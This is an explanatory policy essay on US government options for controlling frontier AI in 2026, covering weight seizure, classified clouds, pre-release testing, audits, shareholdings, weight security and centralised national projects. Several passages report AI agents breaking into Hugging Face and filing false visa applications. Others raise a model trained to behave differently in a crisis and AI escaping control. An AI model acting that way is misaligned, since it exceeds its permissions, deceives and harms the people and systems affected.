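Michael first claimed that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during an operation. The government later abandoned this claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the Washington court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and supplying new versions. The same reasoning would apply to a copy on a state supercomputer, since the company would have trained that too. To end its dependence on the company, the department would have to retrain the model itself or control how the company trains the next one.

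### Files and engineers

If officials did find a legal way to demand the weights, a company could copy the file in an afternoon, before any court could rule. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after it sued. A judge could order the government to delete an unlawfully taken copy, but the government would still know what it had learned from it.

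The order would not give the government the people who made the model. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and courts do not force employees to stay with an employer they want to leave. An AI researcher who resigns can easily find another job. Those who stay can comply by handing over only the files the order lists and volunteering nothing more.

When Truman seized the steel mills, the union called off its strike and the companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. Production continued because the people who knew how to make steel kept working. When the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners, the workers went on strike for 53 days.

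How much unwilling staff matter depends on what the government wants to do. Running a finished model takes a small group of competent engineers, whom the government could hire from contractors or other AI companies. It may not need the model's makers to remove its refusals either, since researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from openly published models with modest retraining. The government would need the company's researchers most to build a successor, so an order could produce a usable copy of the current model fairly quickly but probably not the next one.

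It is hard to know how many engineers would refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some would object even at companies that had reached agreements with the government. But signing a brief requires much less sacrifice than resigning, and the signers are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

### Cooperation without an order

A government may not need to compel a company to transfer its AI. It can offer contracts, it controls the clearances needed for secret work, and it can make business harder for a company that falls out of favour. On this view, the law matters less than it seems because executives will agree to most requests before officials resort to orders.

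The Anthropic dispute partly supports this. Under pressure, the company gave up most of its restrictions. It was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after its formal exclusion, when Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close here". That spring it gave government partners access to Mythos, its new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and put substantial resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. A government that can choose between suppliers also often has no reason to force one of them, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

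In this dispute, most of the pressure on Anthropic came from other companies' fear of losing military work if they dealt with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, whereas its agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year. The strongest threat was therefore largely Hegseth's general ban, which had no legal basis. The exclusion that survived is narrower, but the department can still make its contractors remove Claude from work they do for it.

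Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that refusing the Pentagon will become riskier for every AI company if the Washington ruling stands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Seventeen former national security officials agree. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also warned that the exclusion could deprive the government of advanced AI, and pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. Threatening a company's clearances has a similar drawback, because a department that drops a cleared supplier may wait a long time for a new one to qualify. Vetting for Anthropic's clearances took 18 months.

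Pressure also had a limit, since Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions even when that put billions of dollars at risk. The government mostly obtained use of the companies' models, and OpenAI's stayed in the cloud under the Pentagon agreement. A company concedes somewhat more when it lets the government host a copy of its model, and Los Alamos already has one through contracts and goodwill. Handing over control of future training would be a far larger concession than dropping Anthropic's two restrictions, and a company's researchers would have to agree to it as well as its executives.

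## What governments can get without moving the model

The US government has no easy legal way to take a company's model weights, but officials can get most of what they have asked for without the weights. They can use the model in a classified commercial cloud, test it before release, or have auditors watch the company. They can also lend the company land, take some of its shares, or give orders to its data centre. In 2026 the US government did some of these things and only talked about others.

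### Classified commercial clouds

Some technology companies own data centres that connect only to the government's secret networks, and employ people with security clearances to run them. Amazon opened one for American intelligence agencies in 2014. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud computing at every level of secrecy. An AI company must still send a copy of its weights to one of these data centres, as OpenAI did to Los Alamos, but the copy runs on a cloud company's machines instead of the state's.

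An agency can use a model on secret documents by renting chips in an isolated cloud instead of building a supercomputer. The cloud usually has chips that AI companies already use, so engineers should have less software to adapt than on an unusual government machine. Renting may cost more than buying if the agency keeps the chips busy for years. The cloud can also run short of chips at busy times because it cannot pass secret work to its owner's public data centres.

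Some arrangements leave the agency more dependent on the AI company than others. Anthropic could not interfere with the copies of Claude that the Department of War used, whereas OpenAI kept control of its safety software in the Pentagon's cloud. An agency that fears a sudden loss of service would prefer the arrangement with Anthropic, though it would still have to trust the company that owns the cloud.

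### The Genesis consortium

Scientists whose work is not secret can use the newest models on the companies' ordinary machines, without a classified cloud. The Genesis Mission Consortium, which began in February 2026, exists partly to pay for this. On 8 October the White House announced that 11 partners had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (prepaid time on a company's computers). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to Wilkinson. That leaves $700 million for the other eight, including Anthropic and Google.

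*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Energy Department announced $159 million in new Genesis awards at about the same time. The companies' pledge was 15 times as large, but they presumably valued their tools at customer prices, which are higher than what it costs a company to supply credits. It is also only a pledge, and how much of it has reached the laboratories is not publicly known.

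Credits give scientists quick, cheap access to up-to-date models but no say in how the companies develop them. When the free credits run out, a laboratory that has built its research around them will have to start paying or change its methods.

### Testing before release

The order that Trump signed on 2 June sets out how the government can examine a model early. In the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has four parts:

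1. The NSA and other agencies create a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
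4. The developer and the government together choose those partners.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a powerful model before the public does, usually so they can repair their own systems. Anthropic had already released its Mythos model this way, and on the day of the White House's executive order it expanded access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

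Beyond testing, the fourth part lets officials influence who gets a valuable tool first, and Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* relays a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. The warning is reasonable given what happened to Anthropic in February.

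The order does not request the model's weights. It requires protection against "insider risk" (the danger of leaks or theft by people with legitimate access), and that protection would matter even more if officials ever received a copy of the weights.

The agencies met the order's deadline of 1 August. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". So the government seems to have reviewed at least one leading model, though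 outsiders have only the company's account of how it went.

Early testing can miss harm that occurs before a model's release, as in the July breach of Hugging Face. After release, customers connect the model to new tools and data, and it may then do things that a month of testing did not reveal.

### Auditors and officials inside the company

Someone working inside the company could watch for problems at both of these stages. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September, partly provides for this. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text, in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives the reports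 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The reports go to the board, and the accord does not appear to give the government a right to see them. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories are to agree on standards among themselves at regular meetings. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called this "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each company assessing only its own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) adds that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

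The deadlines the companies accepted in December all fall by the end of January 2027, and CNA reports that the internal team is due a month earlier. So outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have kept their promises.

A government that wanted more information could station its own inspectors in the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, where they can walk around the site and look for problems. An inspector at an AI company might read training logs and talk to engineers. The government would then get earlier and fuller information than a 30-day test provides, if it could find inspectors who understood what they saw. The inspectors would still need separate authority to stop anything.

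### Company machines on federal land

The government can also let a company build its own data centre on public land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for such projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The company buys and owns the chips, while the government supplies the land and perhaps guards, quicker permits and access to power.

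By itself, a lease gives the government a landlord's rights but no access to the model. Officials can ask for more in return for the land, such as some chips reserved for public research, security standards for the building, or priority use of the machines in an emergency. The state would get newer and larger machines than it could easily afford, but it would have to wait years for construction and share them with paying customers.

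A company that trained its models on a guarded federal site would also be easier to take over later. Officials would not have to move the weights or build a suitable machine, because both would already be on the site. A cautious company might therefore insist on a long lease that narrowly limits the government's emergency powers, or build elsewhere.

### Shares in the company

In early June, reporters learned that officials were discussing public shareholdings in the leading AI companies, and Trump confirmed it. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had discussed the idea with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that would give Americans a share of AI companies' profits. In July, the press reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi,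 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

Under Altman's plan, as Hill and Menke describe it in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each hand over a 5 per cent stake, worth about $800 billion in total. Hill and Menke think this is far too little. If the fund sold a tenth of its shares each year and the rest grew by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion in ten years. They calculate that maintaining Social Security benefits alone will take an extra $2.6 trillion by 2032. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public stake of 50 per cent.

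None of these proposals appears to have led to a deal. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about taking stakes in the two companies. A person familiar with the matter had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake. OpenAI received about $11 billion from investors in November, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) does not name the US government among them. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion.

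However, the administration does take shares in other technology companies. In 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9 per cent of the company, without a board seat. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies about $2 billion in grants for quantum computing in exchange for shares.

A small stake would do little to help officials use a model or direct its development. If OpenAI's donation followed the Intel pattern, the government would receive part of the profits and have almost no say in what the company trained. A "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, can give a government more control than 5 per cent of the ordinary shares. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Sanders's plan might give the government half of the votes, and it could then probably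 block any director it disliked.

Shares also give the government a reason to go easy on the company, because officials would be weighing a model's danger against the value of the public's stake. If the government held 5 per cent of OpenAI, and delaying a dangerous model cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $6.25 billion.

### Orders to the company's own data centre

A government could direct development by taking over the company's decisions while leaving the model, the machines and the engineers where they are. An official would decide what the company trained next, who could use the result and when to shut it down. When Truman seized the steel mills, the companies' presidents similarly kept running them for the government.

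For training future models, this would be much more useful than a national laboratory, because the companies' sites have far more computing power, and staff who know how to use it. Some orders could also take effect quickly, as the 90-minute order about Fable 5 showed.

Telling a company to stop is much easier than telling it how to build something. If officials ordered a change to a training run and the engineers replied that it would take four months, the officials might be unable to tell whether the change was really that hard or the engineers were politely refusing. They would need their own AI researchers to judge. They might also have to direct both the AI developer and the company that owns the computers, since Anthropic trains on Amazon's machines and OpenAI on Oracle's.

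The US government has not taken this kind of control over any AI company's training. The Fable 5 order concerned only customers. Orders to train a particular model would also need legal authority that no court has tested.

### The alternatives compared

The table compares these alternatives with a hosted copy like the one at Los Alamos. The entries are rough judgements, except for the dates and prices given above.

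| Arrangement | Speed | Cost to the state | Secrecy of the state's work | Control | Freshness of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified commercial cloud | Weeks or months, once the cloud exists | Rent | High | Over use, within the contract | Fairly current if updates are frequent |
| Testing before release | Up to 30 days for each model | Examiners and a benchmark | Moderate, since the company may see the questions | None over release under the June order | Newer than the public's |
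| Auditors or officials inside | Months to set up | Small | Not suited to secret work | Information only, unless a law adds powers | Can include models still in training |
| Company machines on federal land | Years | Land and services | Moderate unless the lease reserves isolated machines | Whatever the lease provides | Current |
| Shares | Months of negotiation | Nothing if donated | None | Very little at 5 per cent | No use of the model |
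| Orders to the data centre | Hours to stop, months to redirect | Expert staff, perhaps compensation | Low unless the company's staff have clearances | High | Current, including the next model |
| Hosted copy | About seven months at Los Alamos | Computer time and staff | High | Over one copy | Months old, and ageing |

A classified cloud matches or beats the hosted copy in most columns. Neither option gives the government control over the company. Officials who want both control and secrecy would have to combine several arrangements.

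### The case for soft nationalisation

The theory of soft nationalisation predicts that the US government will combine measures like these, and tighten them as AI becomes more powerful, while leaving the companies in private hands. It begins with the government's long-standing aim of staying ahead of every rival in military power and technology. Private American companies will probably be among the first to build AI that alters the balance of power, so officials will want more influence over them. The theory describes thirteen sets of policy levers that officials could use, which fall into four groups:

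- **Management.** Officials might begin by monitoring a company and inspecting its work. Later they could station a permanent liaison there, take seats on its board and finally approve its executives. They could likewise move from ordinary contracts to joint research, and then merge the company's most important teams into a federal agency.
- **Operations.** A duty to report large training runs could become a duty to get permission for them, and in the extreme case a ban. The government could also restrict a company's customers, the uses of its models and its supply of computing. At the far end of this scale, one agency would distribute all advanced AI and allocate the chips.
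- **Security.** The government might vet researchers, limit their travel, classify their discoveries and audit the company's defences against hackers. It could require developers to test models in isolation, or demand a switch that lets officials turn a system off.
- **Finance.** Officials could buy a small stake, demand a golden share, acquire a majority or buy the whole company. They could also tax AI profits specially or cap investors' returns.

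Security officials usually have fairly specific worries, so the theory predicts that combinations of levers will satisfy them. If China and Saudi Arabia began to lure away hundreds of leading researchers with enormous salaries, Washington could restrict the researchers' travel, place liaisons in the companies to identify the most important people, and fund joint projects that paid them better. If China instead made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, officials could pay American companies to develop military AI, vet the staff, and take board seats to make sure the work got done. Officials would not need to own the companies in either case, or care much about how the companies sold their chatbots.

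Ownership is a last resort in this theory because it is expensive and may be self-defeating. American policymakers tend to credit the country's lead in AI to competition between private companies, which a single state owner would end. Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest companies in the world, and their AI work is tied to their other products. Their shareholders would fight a takeover in Congress and the courts. Buying all of OpenAI at November's valuation would cost $1.25 trillion and still leave its competitors in private hands.

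The theory allows for exceptions, because a small company with a single alarming product is much easier to absorb than Google. If a small biotechnology company built an AI that could design viruses to kill particular ethnic groups, the government might buy the whole company, classify its methods and forbid anyone else to do similar research.

Critics object that these reasons treat AI as an ordinary industry. If officials became convinced that a system could win a war outright or escape human control, they would be unlikely to leave it alone to protect share prices. Congress can pass emergency laws in days, and many of the legal and financial obstacles would disappear once enough members were frightened. The result would be full nationalisation or its practical equivalent.

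Defenders of the theory reply that owning AI is different from controlling it, and that governments want control mainly over military and security uses. They also expect officials to become alarmed over several years and to try milder measures in the meantime. The success or failure of those measures would then affect whether the government moves the model.

The critics are probably right that fear would make the costs of ownership seem small, but they also need to show what ownership would add. In an emergency, an order to stop or redirect a system would work faster than a purchase. Ownership would help most if managers kept resisting on behalf of their shareholders, because the government, as owner, could replace them and accept the losses. A sufficiently dangerous AI would therefore make a transfer of control much more likely, whatever its legal form, but would not necessarily make a national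 laboratory a better place to run or train the system.

The theory is also so broad that it is hard to refute. Most large industries, including restaurants, have to file reports and accept inspections, but people don't call them softly nationalised. The theory is more useful if it predicts that federal control over the AI companies will grow stronger from year to year.

### Did control tighten in 2026?

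The June order became weaker as officials drafted it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made government reviews mandatory. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that a later draft, from May, set a 90-day review period, which many AI companies wanted shortened. Trump then postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, and in the final order he asked for only 30 days. Later that month, the Fable 5 order moved sharply in the opposite direction. In September, Trump announced that the companies would "police themselves". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation after the June order.

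Even so, the government ended the year with more capacity to control AI than it had at the start. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the June order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions, including the NSA's classified tests. If Congress made reviews compulsory, as the Gottheimer bill proposes, the agencies would already have a procedure and some experience using it. According to the accord, its steps might also become law one day.

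Tam notes in *United States* that by late November Congress had passed none of the bills for compulsory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers. But California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These state laws impose real duties, but they give the federal government no control, so they only weakly support a theory about national security.

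The events of 2026 fit the prediction that officials would choose measures short of ownership. Even the talks about shares mostly concerned paying money to the public. The evidence for steadily tightening control is mixed, because one forceful order came between two voluntary agreements. The year's events could not test the critics' main claim, since no AI did anything alarming enough to make officials disregard the downsides of a takeover.

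### When only a state machine will do

Some secrets may not leave a government's own network. U.S. law puts nuclear weapon designs in a special category called Restricted Data, and a cloud approved for other military secrets is not automatically approved for them. The weapons laboratories also keep their simulation programs and test records on their own machines. An AI agent that runs hundreds of simulations and reads the results has to work close to those machines, and a laboratory that wants to retrain a model on its secret data also needs the model's weights.

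This is the best case for a hosted copy, but it depends partly on rules that officials can change. If the Energy Department approved a commercial cloud for weapons data and moved the simulations there, the laboratories would have much less need to run the model themselves. They might still refuse, because putting more of the country's nuclear secrets in a company's building would give spies a new target.

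A government may also fear that the company will withdraw the model in the middle of a war, go bankrupt or fall under foreign influence. A contract would not reassure officials who expected the company to break it, but they could ask a trusted third party to hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it only if the company stopped providing the service. That would avoid the cost of running the model every day, though the copy would become outdated unless the company kept replacing it. The government would also need suitable machines ready to run it. If a few hours without the model could lose a battle, officials would want a copy already running on hardware they controlled, perhaps at a military base rather than a national laboratory.

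Officials might instead distrust the model itself, for example because they suspect someone at the company trained it to behave differently in a crisis. Moving it to a state supercomputer would not remove that danger, because any hidden behaviour would be in the weights.

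## What a move would change in security, safety and power

A move to a state supercomputer might make a model's weights harder to steal. National laboratories have armed guards, isolated networks and staff with security clearances, so officials might well think a model would be safer there. The actual gain in security would depend largely on what happens to the company's own copy.

### Five levels of security

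RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for its 2024 report. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Encryption and multi-step logins |
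| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, with a log of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

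Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that none of the companies yet met SL3. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top of the scale, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. According to SecurityWeek, RAND's report suggested that some of the necessary measures could take five years. That is a rough estimate for the slowest measures, such as chips that decrypt weights only inside sealed hardware, not a minimum for reaching SL5. Some of the experts thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a determined great power.

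The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, wants the companies to be able to meet SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Many of the defences are based on government practice. For example, buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and nobody could be alone with the most sensitive machines.

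Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough, and suggest that the government may have to help. Officials can vet engineers who work in a company's own data centre, so this help would not require a state supercomputer.

### Guards and extra copies

Guards and isolated networks make a site harder to enter, but they have not made government secrets safe. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and both the NSA and the CIA have lost their own hacking tools. A national laboratory would also buy the same chips as everyone else, and Thiergart and colleagues point out that current commercial AI chips come with no promise of protection against physical tampering.

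The Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, says in a proposal that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. It proposes that the government first build small, highly secure sites that could run models but not pre-train them. These could serve as "emergency" homes for a model found to be dangerous only after its company had trained it. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them. This plan is close to the move that officials might want, but it requires new buildings.

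However secure a government laboratory is, giving it a copy of a model would not protect the copy the company keeps. Suppose that each year spies have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model from the company and would have a 2 per cent chance of stealing it from the laboratory. If both hold a copy, the chance that spies steal at least one in a year is 1 − (0.9 × 0.98), or 11.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the two thefts are independent, but any second copy adds some risk. The company would have to delete its own copy to bring the risk down to 2 per cent.

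RAND lists extra, less secure copies of a model as a route for thieves, and this is supported by two past leaks that didn't require a break-in at the developer. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the company's models.

A company is unlikely to delete a model that it sells. It might agree to delete one that was too dangerous to sell or that it used only for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider the second case, because they expect AI that can automate AI research to become more valuable inside a company than as a product. Their standard would keep each set of machines with direct access to the weights in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. A developer wanting this protection would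 have to choose the building before training began. Security is therefore a better argument for training a future model at a guarded site than for installing a copy of a current one.

Keeping the weights in very few places also makes it easier for inspectors to learn how countries are using an AI, because inspectors must be able to watch every machine that runs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends it for this reason.

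Isolation could also contain the AI itself. An agent on a network with no outside connection could hardly have broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agent did in July. But inside a weapons laboratory, the machines it could reach would hold nuclear secrets, so the laboratory would have to restrict the agent's access within the network too.

### Has China already stolen the weights?

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, said in a podcast after the November elections that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies. He added that this would, in a sense, give it more extensive access to frontier models than the US government has. He mentioned the possible theft in a list of problems that Congress could fix and cited no evidence for it.

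The best public evidence concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than the theft of weights. In September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on a large scale. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* describes the advisory and mentions no stolen weights. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. China's embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI.

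Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities, but not its weights. The scale of the distillation is slight evidence against the claim, because a laboratory that already had Claude's weights would not need thousands of fake accounts to query it. But Chinese intelligence might steal a model without sharing it with Chinese companies. Google's security researchers, whose report CNN also covers, say that hackers are increasingly targeting company models and source code, though this does not show that they have succeeded.

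The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Wiblin's comparison with Washington is roughly right if China has the newest weights. American agencies have copies of some models, but they are bound by the companies' terms and their copies become outdated. A thief could retrain a model without contractual limits, though running it widely would still take a lot of chips. China may have the newest weights, but no public evidence proves it.

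If the claim is true, the leak is at the companies, and a copy at Los Alamos would not stop it. Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists and officials ranked the field's needs, and put a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI first in importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security. That is a reason for caution about some of their recommendations, but less so about this one, since deterrence is a job for governments.

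### Safety features for a single state project

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a single government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. This would be a much larger change than a hosted copy. She assumes that AGI could threaten the whole world if its builders are careless, and that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to make it behave as intended. The project would aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, but its leaders should be ready to abandon that aim if they learn they cannot achieve it safely.

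She proposed seven features based on interviews with experts. She does not name the danger behind every feature, so the last column of the table is partly interpretation.

| Feature | How it would work | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff must report warning signs and have a protected way to dissent | Leaders hear of a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can halt work, and each new stage needs a case that it is safe | The project continues past a known danger |
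| Board oversight | Technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approve or block major steps | Project leaders take grave risks unchecked |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the managers and estimate the chance of catastrophe | Managers judge their own work |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for theft, military threats and power grabs inside the project | Leaders improvise in a crisis |
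| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with treaties, perhaps through controls in chips | Countries reject a treaty because they cannot verify it |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI may do in research, and oversight grows as the work speeds up | AI research outruns human supervision |

Under her reporting plan, staff would send reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. These thresholds would be lower than the ones for stopping work, to give leaders time to think. For emergencies she recommends something like CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.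 An employee who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint, not just record it.

The board is probably the most important feature, because the reports and audits are of little use unless somebody can act on them. It would also face the most pressure. A president who thought China was about to win would want quick approval, and in a secret project the public might never learn that the board had objected.

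Most of these features do not need a state project, since Congress could give an expert board power over private laboratories or require companies to protect employees who dissent. The list is therefore better as advice on running a centralised project than as an argument for having one.

### Fewer developers and fewer outsiders

The best safety argument for centralisation is that it would reduce competition. A company that spends six extra months testing a model may lose its customers to one that doesn't. A single American project would have no domestic competitor, so it could take the extra time. Centralisation would also reduce the number of teams that could make a disastrous mistake. If five developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of an AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 9.6 per cent. A single project would be safer as long as its own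 risk was lower than that.

Moving powerful AI to state supercomputers might not keep its risks down, because the race with China would continue and secrecy would remove some of the checks that companies face now. Outside researchers can test a commercial model as soon as it goes on sale. The public learned from company disclosures that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and filed false visa applications. An employee who revealed a similar incident in a classified project might go to prison. If there were only one project, every agency that used its AI would also inherit any undetected flaw, and no independent team would have a comparable system to check it against.

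Centralisation would also give a few people a great deal of power. A president who wants to do something illegal normally needs many officials, analysts and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI did their work, there would be fewer people to refuse. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but if a government project had built the model, no outside supplier could have objected. A chief executive could misuse an AI too, but a company has competitors, and the government can investigate it.

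A hosted copy would have almost none of these effects, good or bad. The companies would keep competing, and outsiders could still test their products.

### Why rivals might sabotage the project

Centralisation could also provoke other countries. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of an AI data company argue that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

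1. A state that alone had superintelligence could impose its will on everyone else. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would act before the project succeeded.
3. AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.
4. A state that expects sabotage has much less reason to try for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so engineers might mistake the damage for bad luck. If that did not work, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the site would be little help. They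 estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

They are particularly critical of a Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission on China proposed in 2024. They imagine a compound in the American desert, "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". They argue that China would not stand by while the United States built something that could overpower it.

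Visibility alone would probably not put a state site in much more danger than a company's, since analysts already measure commercial data centres from satellite pictures and a foreign intelligence agency can presumably do better. The site's purpose would matter more. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only serve consumers. A company that trains new models alongside a chatbot business is hard to classify, but a secret government project staffed by the country's best researchers looks much more like a bid for dominance. It would also be a more rewarding target, because one successful attack could set back the whole American effort.

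A missile strike on a national laboratory would be an attack on the US government, and a strike on a nuclear weapons laboratory might look like the start of a nuclear war. A rival would therefore probably be more reluctant to bomb a state project than a private one, and more tempted to sabotage it secretly. Guarding the site and keeping it off the internet would not rule out sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges at a guarded state site with no internet connection.

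The theory works only if a rival knows roughly how close a project is to success and believes that sabotage would stop it. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights and code stored elsewhere. If the AI improved quickly once it could do its own research, the rival might notice too late. A government that doubted China's ability to intervene in time might go ahead with the project anyway.

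None of this gives China much reason to attack a copy of an old model used to study plutonium. The risk of an attack comes from training a much more powerful model under state control.

### Bringing in allies

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States share such a project with its allies and with private companies. The project would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. The partners would start with a pilot, increase their investment if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

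The partnership would be one of four institutions. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would check that the rules worked, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Only countries that passed its checks could import advanced chips, which would give both companies and governments a reason to take part.

Belfield argues that this partnership would be more legitimate, and less open to misuse, than a project run by a few technology companies or by one state. It would address some worries about concentrated power, since allied governments could object if Washington wanted to use the AI against its own citizens or its allies. It would do less to reduce the risk of sabotage, because Britain and Japan might feel safer, but China would still face a powerful project that excluded it until the last phase. The partnership would also have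 to vet people from many countries, which would give spies more opportunities.

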